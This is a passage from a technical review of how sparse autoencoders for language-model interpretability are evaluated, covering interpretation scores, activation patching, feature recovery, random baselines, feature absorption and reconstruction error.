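4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over all 640 tokens. This is the latent's score.
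5. Skip the latent if fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments show any variation in its activation.

Scores varied widely among the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for last names 0.33, and one for legal terms 0.19. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" was useless, with a score of −0.11. The highest score, 0.57, went to a latent that looks polysemantic, which GPT-4 described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. A description can score highly even if it lists several unrelated things, because the score measures how well it predicts the activations.

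### Comparison with other directions

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents in each layer of the residual stream, and 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the coordinate axes, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, while ICA looks for directions whose values are as far as possible from a normal distribution.

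The latents scored much higher than all four alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 they were only about as interpretable as the ICA directions, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives.

ICA plausibly came closest because it looks for directions whose values are not normally distributed. A direction that matches one rare feature is usually near zero and occasionally large, whereas one that mixes many unrelated features has roughly normal values because it adds up many small contributions. Among the latents, scores rose with the skew of the activations, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

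It is less clear why the advantage disappears in later layers, and the scores can't distinguish between the possible explanations. Autoencoders may work less well there. Later latents may also be harder to describe, because they build on more computation and are often best described by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't shown. Language models at the time also struggled to spot patterns that depended on the previous or next token.

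Only a small part of the difference disappeared when Cunningham and colleagues repeated the test and limited the number of PCA or ICA directions active at once to the average number of active latents. They added this limit because the original comparison may have been unfair to PCA and ICA. A latent has a negative bias, so it is active only above a threshold, while a PCA direction is active on half of all possible inputs.

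Dictionary size hardly affected the scores, even when the dictionary had fewer latents than the residual stream had dimensions. The average score therefore doesn't measure how much of the activation the dictionary explains, because a small dictionary can explain much less than a large one and still have latents that are just as easy to describe.

Many latents in MLP layers were also more interpretable than the neurons. The published scores for these layers come from dictionaries with the same number of latents as neurons, and the fifth step excludes latents that are almost never active. The scores are good evidence that some directions are easier to describe than single neurons, but not that the autoencoder undid superposition.

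### Limits of the interpretation score

The protocol includes highly activating fragments because random ones rarely contain strong activations. Including them also makes a moderate score easier to get. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on six tokens of each highly activating fragment, and an activation of 1 on one token of each random fragment. A simulator that predicts the same positive value for every token in the highly activating fragments and zero for the rest gets a correlation of 0.22. It distinguishes the two groups of fragments, perhaps by topic, but doesn't identify which tokens activate the latent.

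*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this problem in OpenAI's original data. For 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A baseline that predicted uniform activity in each neuron's five highest-activating fragments, and none elsewhere, averaged 0.227. A score of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence for a description, though the result doesn't show that GPT-4 took a shortcut, because it wasn't told which fragments these were.

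Cunningham and colleagues partly addressed this by recomputing their scores on random fragments alone. The scores fell considerably, but the latents still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers. As another control, Chen recommends giving each latent a description that belongs to a different one. On 49 latents from GPT-2 small, with text cut at random positions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the wrong ones. So the descriptions contain information about the latents.

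Correlation also gives little weight to weak activations. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on five of 640 tokens, 1 on another 50, and 0 on the rest. A description that predicts the five strong activations perfectly but none of the weak ones scores 0.96, even though it is wrong about 50 of the 55 tokens on which the latent is active. This matters because weak activations are often less specific, as they were for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent.

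Newer evaluations usually set a simpler task. In the public benchmark SAEBench, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes it, a language model reads the description and predicts which held-out passages activate the latent. The score is the share of passages it gets right:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if passage $m$ activates the latent and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the prediction. These values don't capture how strongly the latent activates or on which token.

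The result can depend on which language models write and score the descriptions. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train autoencoders, reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators on 97.3% of predictions like these, and that its scores correlated with GPT-5's at 0.81 to 0.94. Smaller models seem to be less interchangeable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the 100 most important latents from a Pythia-1.4B autoencoder averaged 0.551, where guessing gives 0.5, when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model scored them. When the two models swapped roles, the average was 0.669, more than tripling the margin over chance.

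Scores for individual latents are also very noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, using autoencoders for Pythia-160M and the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between latents. For the 2023 method of predicting token activations, reliability was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus when they reworded the description, but −0.02 and −0.05, effectively zero, when they drew different examples from the same text. The ten latents that scored best on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another.

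Averages over many latents were more stable. On Pythia, the mean score for this method stayed between 0.567 and 0.705 across four very different collections of text, including computer code. The comparison between 150 latents and 150 other directions is therefore more trustworthy than the scores of single latents, such as 0.33 for last names. Still, van der Ben and colleagues compared autoencoders only with one another, and there the details of the procedure caused more variation than the type of autoencoder did, so small differences between two published averages may mean very little.

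### Patching latents from one sentence into another

To test whether the model uses the latents, Cunningham and colleagues applied activation patching, which replaces part of the model's activations on one text with their values on another.

Their task was to complete sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob". The target sentence was the same except that "Vanessa" replaced "Bob". They ran the model on the target sentence and saved every latent's activation at each token. Then they ran it on the original sentence, stopped at the chosen layer, and replaced the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at each token position $i$ with

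$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_{i,j} - c_{i,j})\, f_j$$

Here $F$ is the set of latents to patch, $f_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $c_{i,j}$ is its activation on the original sentence and $\bar{c}_{i,j}$ is its activation on the target. In an idealised example, one latent represents "Bob" and has an activation of 3 on the original sentence and 0 on the target, while another represents "Vanessa" and has activations of 0 and 2. Patching both would subtract $3f_{\text{Bob}}$, add $2f_{\text{Vanessa}}$ and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

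They chose which latents to patch first using an existing algorithm that ranks latents by how much patching each one brings the model's predictions closer to those for the target sentence, averaged over 50 examples. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they needed fewer patches to reach a given divergence with latents than with PCA components, and the total change to the residual stream was smaller. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit seems to come from sparsity rather than from having a learned dictionary.

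Patching every latent would still not reproduce the target's predictions exactly. If $F$ contains the whole dictionary, the formula becomes

$$x_i' = \hat{\bar{x}}_i + (x_i - \hat{x}_i)$$

where $\hat{\bar{x}}_i$ is the reconstruction of the target's vector and $\hat{x}_i$ that of the original. The reconstruction error from the original sentence remains. A sparser dictionary has a larger error, which explains why the sparser dictionaries in this experiment could not get as close to the target.

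This reconstruction error contains information that the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so this is a large increase for a change to one layer.

The patching result is better evidence of causal importance than any interpretation score. It shows that relatively few latents hold most of the information distinguishing the two names, even though the autoencoder was not trained for this task. But the experiment used only one, very regular kind of sentence. PCA is also a weak baseline, since its directions maximise variance and there is no particular reason to expect them to match features. The experiment did not compare latents with MLP neurons.

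### Following individual latents

Cunningham and colleagues examined what activates a few of the latents, how they affect the output and which earlier latents activate them. One latent responds mostly to apostrophes, though its weaker activations include other punctuation. It doesn't respond to every apostrophe, because separate latents cover those in words like "I'll" and those in words like "don't".

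To test the latent's effect, they lowered the residual stream along its direction just enough to make the latent inactive. The largest effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token. This fits the interpretation well, because "s" often follows an apostrophe in possessives and in contractions such as "let's". For comparison, they found the residual-stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes. Apostrophes appeared mainly at its high values, and a mixture of other tokens appeared at lower ones.

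The second case was a latent in layer 5, the last layer of Pythia-70M, that is active inside parentheses. Multiplying its direction by the model's output matrix gives the highest scores to variants of the closing parenthesis. To find out what activates it, the researchers took 20 passages on which its activation was at least half its maximum. They ablated each layer 4 latent in turn, reran the model, and ranked the latents by how much the layer 5 latent's activation fell. Repeating this for the most important latents at each step produced a tree of causes going back through the layers. The earlier latents appeared to detect text that often precedes a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms.

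These cases show that a latent's causes, activations and effects can be consistent with one another. They are little evidence of how often this happens, since Cunningham and colleagues searched for suitable latents. Their search for an apostrophe latent first found one that responded mainly to an unusually large residual-stream coordinate, then one for names such as "O'Brien". The tree also covers only strong activations. They tried to find connections from the weights alone, by passing a layer 4 direction through the MLP and comparing the result with layer 5 directions, but found nothing meaningful. They suspect that a single latent's direction is too unlike the vectors the MLP normally receives.

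### Separating labelled concepts

Later researchers looked for measures that don't depend on a written description. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used texts or words with known labels, such as the topic of a news story. They tested public JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and a Llama-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared the latents with what they call "neurons", which are coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer's MLP has added its output. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates should be easier to beat than MLP neurons.

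Their simplest measure takes the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and finds the share common to all concepts. For four parts of speech, this share was about 38% for the coordinates and 18% for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents. But a coordinate that is always large ranks near the top for every concept, even if it has nothing to do with any of them, so the overlap may exaggerate how polysemantic the coordinates are.

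Their main measure compares whole distributions. For each unit $j$, they estimate the distribution $f_{j,i}$ of its activations on each of $k$ concepts and calculate

$$D_j = \sqrt{\frac{H(M_j) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_{j,i})}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy and $M_j$ is the average of the $k$ distributions. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If a unit's activations are spread evenly from 0 to 2 for one concept and from 1 to 3 for another, $D_j$ is 0.71. The table gives the average over all units.

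| Labels (number of concepts) | Gemma coordinates | Gemma, 16k latents | Gemma, 65k latents | Llama-8B coordinates | Llama-8B latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 | 0.367 | 0.597 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 | 0.366 | 0.698 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.291 | 0.643 |
| Encyclopaedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 | 0.436 | 0.718 |
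| Named entities (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 | 0.325 | 0.698 |

The latents separate the concepts better in every row. Part of the gain could be an artefact of the measure, which assigns 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. A latent that is active on just one text in the dataset therefore scores 1 automatically. Sparser dictionaries of the same size scored higher throughout, which could reflect cleaner latents, this scoring rule or both.

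Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept while preserving the others. Their method reduces each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept. For example, if an activation of 50 is three times as likely on sports stories as on business stories, and never occurs on other topics, it has a 75% probability of coming from sports, so the method cuts it by 75%, to 12.5. They scored each edit by subtracting the average drop in accuracy on the other concepts from the drop on the target, so a higher score means a more selective edit. For news topics in Gemma, the score was 0.347 with coordinates and 0.601 with 65,000 latents. Across the Gemma tests, which covered confidence as well as accuracy, latents did better than coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons.

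Setting the chosen units to zero was much less selective, and latents did better than coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, zeroing latents harmed the other concepts as much as the target. Many of the latents evidently still carry information about several concepts. This matters because zeroing is the usual way to ablate a latent.

In Llama-8B, editing latents was also usually more selective than editing coordinates, but it damaged the model's general predictions far more. With the proportional method, editing latents raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1 on the five datasets, compared with 0.03 to 0.27 for coordinates. In Gemma, editing latents from the sparser 65,000-latent dictionary usually did less damage than editing coordinates. Whether editing latents does less damage therefore seems to depend on the model or the autoencoder, though most of these results come from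 a single run.

### Words with several meanings

One test uses ambiguous words, because the token stays the same while its meaning changes. For *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in "outer space" and "the space between his teeth". They mainly tested autoencoders on layer 4 of GPT-2 small.

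They first measured the cosine distance between a word's representations in two sentences where it had different meanings. The distance was larger for latent activations than for the model's own activations, so they concluded that the latents are more interpretable. This is weak evidence because sparse vectors tend to be far apart anyway. Two vectors that share no active latents have a distance of 1 whether or not the word has the same meaning in both sentences. They would need to compare these distances with those for same-meaning pairs.

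The main test uses pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. It checks whether the same latent is most active on the word in both sentences, which should happen only if the meanings match. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 60.1% with eight times as many latents as dimensions to 66.7% with 64 times as many, then fell to 65.8% with 128 times as many.

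Public autoencoders did no better. One for GPT-2 small reached 66%. Its top latent was the same in 94% of pairs with matching meanings, but also in 62% of pairs with different meanings. Autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored 51% and 52%, close to chance. The dictionaries might still distinguish the meanings through less active latents, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may represent something other than the word's meaning. But a researcher who labels a word's meaning by its most active latent will often be wrong. The test also gives no accuracy figure for neurons, so it can't show whether latents improve on them.

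Minegishi and colleagues also report that ReLU autoencoders did better than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs, with an F1 score of 0.76 against at most 0.67. Always answering "same meaning" would also give an F1 of 0.67. Their ReLU autoencoder averaged 531 active latents for a vector of only 768 dimensions, while the TopK versions had at most 384 and the JumpReLU versions over 700. None of these is very sparse, and their sparsity differs, so the ranking may not hold for autoencoders with a few dozen active latents, which researchers use more often.

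## Checking whether the dictionary reflects the model's own features

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and have latents that are easy to describe without having found the directions the model uses. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the dictionary, so researchers have tested autoencoders on artificial data, compared them with partly random ones, looked for agreement between training runs, and measured how much the reconstruction error affects the model. Most of these checks use the residual stream, and very few use an MLP layer's neurons or output.

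### Recovering known features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge recovered nearly all the directions in their artificial data, but that data had only twice as many directions as dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder problem with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. This ratio of 32 is closer to that of current dictionaries for language models. Each data vector was a sum of about 20 directions, with strengths near 1. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data.

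When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents for every vector leaves less room for alternative solutions.

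In a second version, the most common features occurred up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Learning the rest would barely reduce the loss, because a feature that occurs in one vector out of 300,000 adds almost nothing to the average error.

Explained variance is therefore poor evidence of recovery. But the test may exaggerate how badly autoencoders do on language models, because 20 active features are a lot for 100 dimensions. Suppose the dictionary is perfect and each latent's reading is the dot product of the vector with the latent's direction. With $k$ features active at strength 1 in $d$ dimensions, the reading for an absent feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.45 here. About 40 absent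 features would have readings above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 present features.

The Gemma autoencoders in the same paper have 2,304 dimensions, 73,728 latents and, in the main comparison, 160 active latents. If real features also pointed in random directions, only about 5 absent features would have readings above 1, compared with 80 present ones. Both cases have 32 latents per dimension, but the artificial case is far harder for a simple encoder, though not impossible, since TopK succeeds.

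TopK also had the advantage that its $k$ was set to the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% at $k = 20$ to 23.4% at $k = 50$.

### A proof of recovery

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that one training method recovers every feature under certain conditions. The method sets a target for how often each latent should be active. It lowers a latent's bias if the latent is active too often and raises it if the latent is almost never active. The practical version, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), uses different targets for different groups of latents, so that some can learn common features and others rare ones.

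The theorem covers a simplified version in which the biases are fixed and the latents don't affect one another during training. Under its assumptions, there is a high probability that every feature soon has a latent pointing in almost the same direction. Those assumptions are very different from the conditions of the artificial test.

| | Korznikov and colleagues' test | Chen and colleagues' theorem |
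|---|---|---|
| Features active at once | About 20 | A fixed small number |
| Frequencies | Equal, or differing by a factor of up to 20,000 | Roughly equal |
| Co-occurrence | Features occur independently | Any two features rarely occur together |
| Number of latents | Equal to the number of features | Usually far larger than the number of features |
| Training method | Four standard designs | Simplified bias adaptation |

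The number of latents makes the biggest difference. If $n$ is the number of features, $s$ features of equal strength are active at once, and each latent is active on a share $p$ of the inputs, the theorem requires roughly

$$M \ge n\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{s}$$

latents. With 384 features, three active at once and $p = 0.01$, that is 384 million latents, although Chen and colleagues used about 1,000 in simulations of this size. They explain the gap by the assumption that latents train independently. In practice, once one latent has learned a feature, the feature largely disappears from the reconstruction error, and other latents have less reason to learn it again. With 20 features active at once, the formula gives a number above $10^{43}$. The theorem therefore has nothing to say about the test that three of the four designs failed, and the two results don't conflict.

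The condition on co-occurrence is a bigger problem for language. For any two features, the second must be present in well under $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the first one's occurrences, where $n$ is the number of features. For 10,000 features, that limit is 1%. But every mention of a dog is also a mention of an animal, so the animal feature is present in 100% of the dog feature's occurrences. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

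Both papers also assume that an activation vector is a sum of feature directions. This is less plausible for neuron activations than for the MLP's input, because neuron activations have passed through the nonlinearity. Suppose features A and B each add 1 to a ReLU neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron's bias is −1. The neuron's activation is 0 when either feature occurs alone and 1 when both occur, so adding a fixed direction for A to one for B can't reproduce it. An autoencoder would need a separate latent for the combination. Neither paper tests feature recovery on data like this.

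### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations while holding part of each one at or near random values. They used three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
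- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, so chance largely determines which text activates each latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

If high scores depend on learned features, these versions should do much worse than ordinary autoencoders. The table compares BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents on the residual stream in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probe accuracy is for a classifier that uses one latent, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score, from the RAVEL benchmark, is the average of how well an edit changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and how well it leaves others unchanged, such as which language people speak there.

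| Version | Explained variance | Probe accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Fully trained latents averaged 0.90 on automatic interpretation, and soft-frozen latents averaged 0.88. Guessing would score 0.5. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

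Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, and that these tests therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The claim that they match is too strong, because it relies on the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for the other tests, and no single baseline does well on every test. Across two models, three layers and two autoencoder designs, the trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

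An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on the editing test, because leaving every fact unchanged succeeds completely at one half of the task and fails at the other. One frozen autoencoder for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on the probes, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. In layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. We therefore learn almost nothing from the editing test about these two sites. In layer 12, by contrast, the trained autoencoder scores 0.22 above an edit that does nothing, while the frozen decoder scores only about 0.05 above it.

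The soft-frozen decoder is a more serious challenge, because it did as well as the trained decoder on editing and nearly as well on interpretation. But it is much less random than its name suggests. A latent can turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A latent with a similarity of 0.6 can carry a lot of information about the feature, even if, as Korznikov and colleagues calculate, it has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature.

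They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score fell only to 0.681. So the test does seem rather insensitive to the exact decoder directions.

Interpretation scores depend on which text activates a latent, and the encoder determines that. An autoencoder with a trainable encoder could therefore have interpretable latents even if its decoder were random. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for this test, and most of its latents scored poorly.

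Probing has a different weakness, which is that some of the 73,728 latents will correlate with a label by chance. This helps explain why even random encoder directions reached 0.638. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. They sensibly advise training the baselines alongside every new design. They ran the language-model baselines only on the residual stream, so the size of the gap at an MLP site is unknown.

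### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can have a large effect without showing what the model normally does. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would change the answer if it were nonzero, but it is always 0 in ordinary use. The model therefore doesn't use this representation of the concept.

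A researcher now patches along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input with the concept, $(1,0)$, to one without it, $(0,0)$. The patched activation is the projection of $(1,0)$ onto that direction, which is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The second coordinate rises from 0 to 0.5, and the answer changes. The edit has created a path from the concept to the answer that the model did not use before.

An edited latent's direction could combine one component that varies on ordinary text with another that affects the output. To rule this out, a researcher can check whether the component that affects the output also varies on ordinary text.

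### Autoencoders for untrained models

Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, the average scores for these autoencoders were similar to those for autoencoders trained on trained models. High scores can therefore come from structure that exists before the model is trained.

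A sparse autoencoder could find interpretable latents even in an untrained transformer, because the transformer still gives each token its own random embedding and adds it to the residual stream. A latent that responds to one token, such as "the", would be easy to describe and would correctly identify something in the activations, but it wouldn't reflect anything the model had learned. For an MLP layer, comparing the trained model with an untrained one would be most useful for complicated features, such as a topic or a grammatical role, because a random layer is less likely to compute those.

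### Agreement between seeds

Correct dictionaries should agree across random seeds as well as across sizes. Chen and colleagues tested agreement between seeds on the output of the MLP in layer 26 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained autoencoders with about 66,000 latents using three seeds. For each latent, they looked for a similar one in both other runs and counted how many latents had a match at similarity thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9.

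TopK was the least consistent method. The L1 method was more consistent than GBA in three of four comparisons and less consistent in the fourth. These comparisons cover only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33), ranked by their largest activation or by how far that activation stands out from their usual values. The results are therefore weak evidence about a typical latent.

L1's advantage fits the earlier finding from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a penalty on total activation helps determine which of several equivalent solutions an autoencoder learns. Chen and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found the same difference between L1 and TopK. TopK did worst here, although it was by far the best method for recovering artificial features. Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive on Gemma, and suspect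 that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simplified data.

Agreement between seeds is useful evidence that the latents didn't arise by chance, but it doesn't show that they reflect the model's own features, because the training loss can lead every run to the same mistake.

### Agreement between dictionary sizes

Changing the dictionary's size causes a deeper problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique and complete and whose latents can't be broken into smaller parts. They trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

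Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the latent contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the stitched dictionary probably contains the same information twice, so they replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary with their counterparts from the larger one.

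In the larger of the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller one, and these mostly reduced the error. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 above its usual level, while the larger one's error was 0.29 above its own. Smaller dictionaries therefore leave out whole features, as well as describing some too broadly.

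A larger dictionary may combine features that a smaller one keeps separate, so it isn't simply a more complete version of the smaller one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use one. If the two directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1, the separate activations add up to 2, while the combined latent needs an activation of only 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so an L1 penalty favors the combined latent even if the model represents blue and square independently.

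To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. They trained it to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary using an average of four out of 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E.

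GPT-4o-mini could often identify a latent from descriptions of its active meta-latents, choosing the right one from five options 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents with the closest latents from that dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

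This is good evidence that many latents share components, but weaker evidence that those components are the true features, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Some of the components are odd. For example, a latent for the Android operating system included one for Californian cities. The model might have a feature for Einstein whose direction happens to be close to those of related subjects. The meta-SAE is also itself trained to be sparse, so it could create combinations of its own.

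Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders with several dictionary sizes and choosing the size that suits the task. This is reasonable for finding examples or controlling an output, but less satisfactory for counting a model's features, because the count depends on the size of the dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found an example in the neuron activations of their one-layer model. A small dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

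Splitting can be harmless, since the narrower latents may be what a researcher needs. Chen and colleagues' definition of an identifiable feature allows another dictionary to split the feature into several pieces, as long as each piece belongs to only one original feature. The base64 latents could meet this condition, but "blue square" doesn't because it belongs to two features.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *snake*", and the dictionary has a latent for each. Every "snake" starts with S, so the autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by including "starts with S" in the direction of the snake latent. The latent that seems to represent "starts with S" then responds to words that start with S, except "snake", even though the reconstruction is still perfect and still contains the information about the first letter.

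A researcher who uses this latent to find words that start with S will miss some of them, and the examples that activate it most strongly don't show which ones. Splitting means that a researcher has to find several latents for one feature, while absorption leaves arbitrary exceptions even in a latent with the right description. Because rewarding sparsity predictably leads to absorption, training with another seed may not remove it.

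Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce absorption by changing the training text. They replaced each token with an ellipsis with 30% probability, ran the language model on the altered text, and trained the autoencoder on the resulting activations. This was meant to stop features from always occurring together. They used Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

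With 20 active latents, the absorption score (higher is better) rose from 86.1 to 88.5 in Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 in Gemma. Explained variance fell by less than one percentage point in both. Masking half the tokens raised the Pythia score further, to 89.6, but reduced explained variance by 2.6 points.

On these numbers, masking gives a modest improvement. Allowing 40 active latents instead of 20 raised the Pythia score from 86.1 to 91.6 without any masking. In Gemma, masking made absorption slightly worse with 80 or 160 active latents, and the scores have no error estimates. Masking also can't separate features that occur together by definition. For example, it can remove "snake" from a sentence, but the word always starts with S. Masking should work better for features that occur together only because of the surrounding text.

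### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary could contain only real features and still miss much of what the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues' reconstruction raised Pythia-70M's perplexity from 25 to 40, so the probability the model typically gives the correct next token fell from 4% to 2.5%.

That was an early autoencoder for a small model, and larger dictionaries leave out less. Leask and colleagues replaced the residual-stream vector in GPT-2 small with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the damage from zeroing the whole vector this avoided. The share rose from 91.5% with 768 latents to 98.0% with 98,304. Squared error fell proportionally less than the remaining damage, from 2.72 to 1.14, and the last doubling of the dictionary reduced it by only 6%.

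A figure like 98% can overstate how good an autoencoder is, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. If zeroing raised the loss by 10, the remaining 2% would be an increase of 0.2, which is still substantial for a change to one layer. The figure is useful for comparing autoencoders at the same site, but the direct change in loss is a better guide to how much an autoencoder misses.

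The harm an error does also depends on its direction. In a 2024 post, Gurnee reported that replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions harmed a model's predictions more than adding random errors of the same size, which makes the reconstruction error hard to dismiss as noise. One plausible reason is that the error contains features the dictionary has missed. In 512 dimensions, a random error typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given direction that a later layer uses. An error consisting of one missed feature could lie exactly along such a direction.

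Researchers can avoid some of the damage by leaving the reconstruction error in place when they edit latents, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their patching experiment. An edit that changes no latents then leaves the model exactly as it was. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this separates the effect of the edit from that of the error, but that the edited activation may still be unlike any the model normally produces.

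Some researchers studying how features affect one another include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a separate component to measure how much a behaviour depends on it. This keeps the calculation accurate, but the error has no description. If removing it changes the behaviour a lot, the named latents explain only part of what the model is doing.

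## Rewriting a neuron in terms of the features of its input

If a researcher has a dictionary for an MLP layer's input vector and treats the reconstruction error as a separate component, they can also use simple arithmetic to calculate how much each active latent raises or lowers a neuron's pre-activation. A neuron that seems to respond to an odd mixture of texts may turn out to respond to a few recognisable combinations of features.

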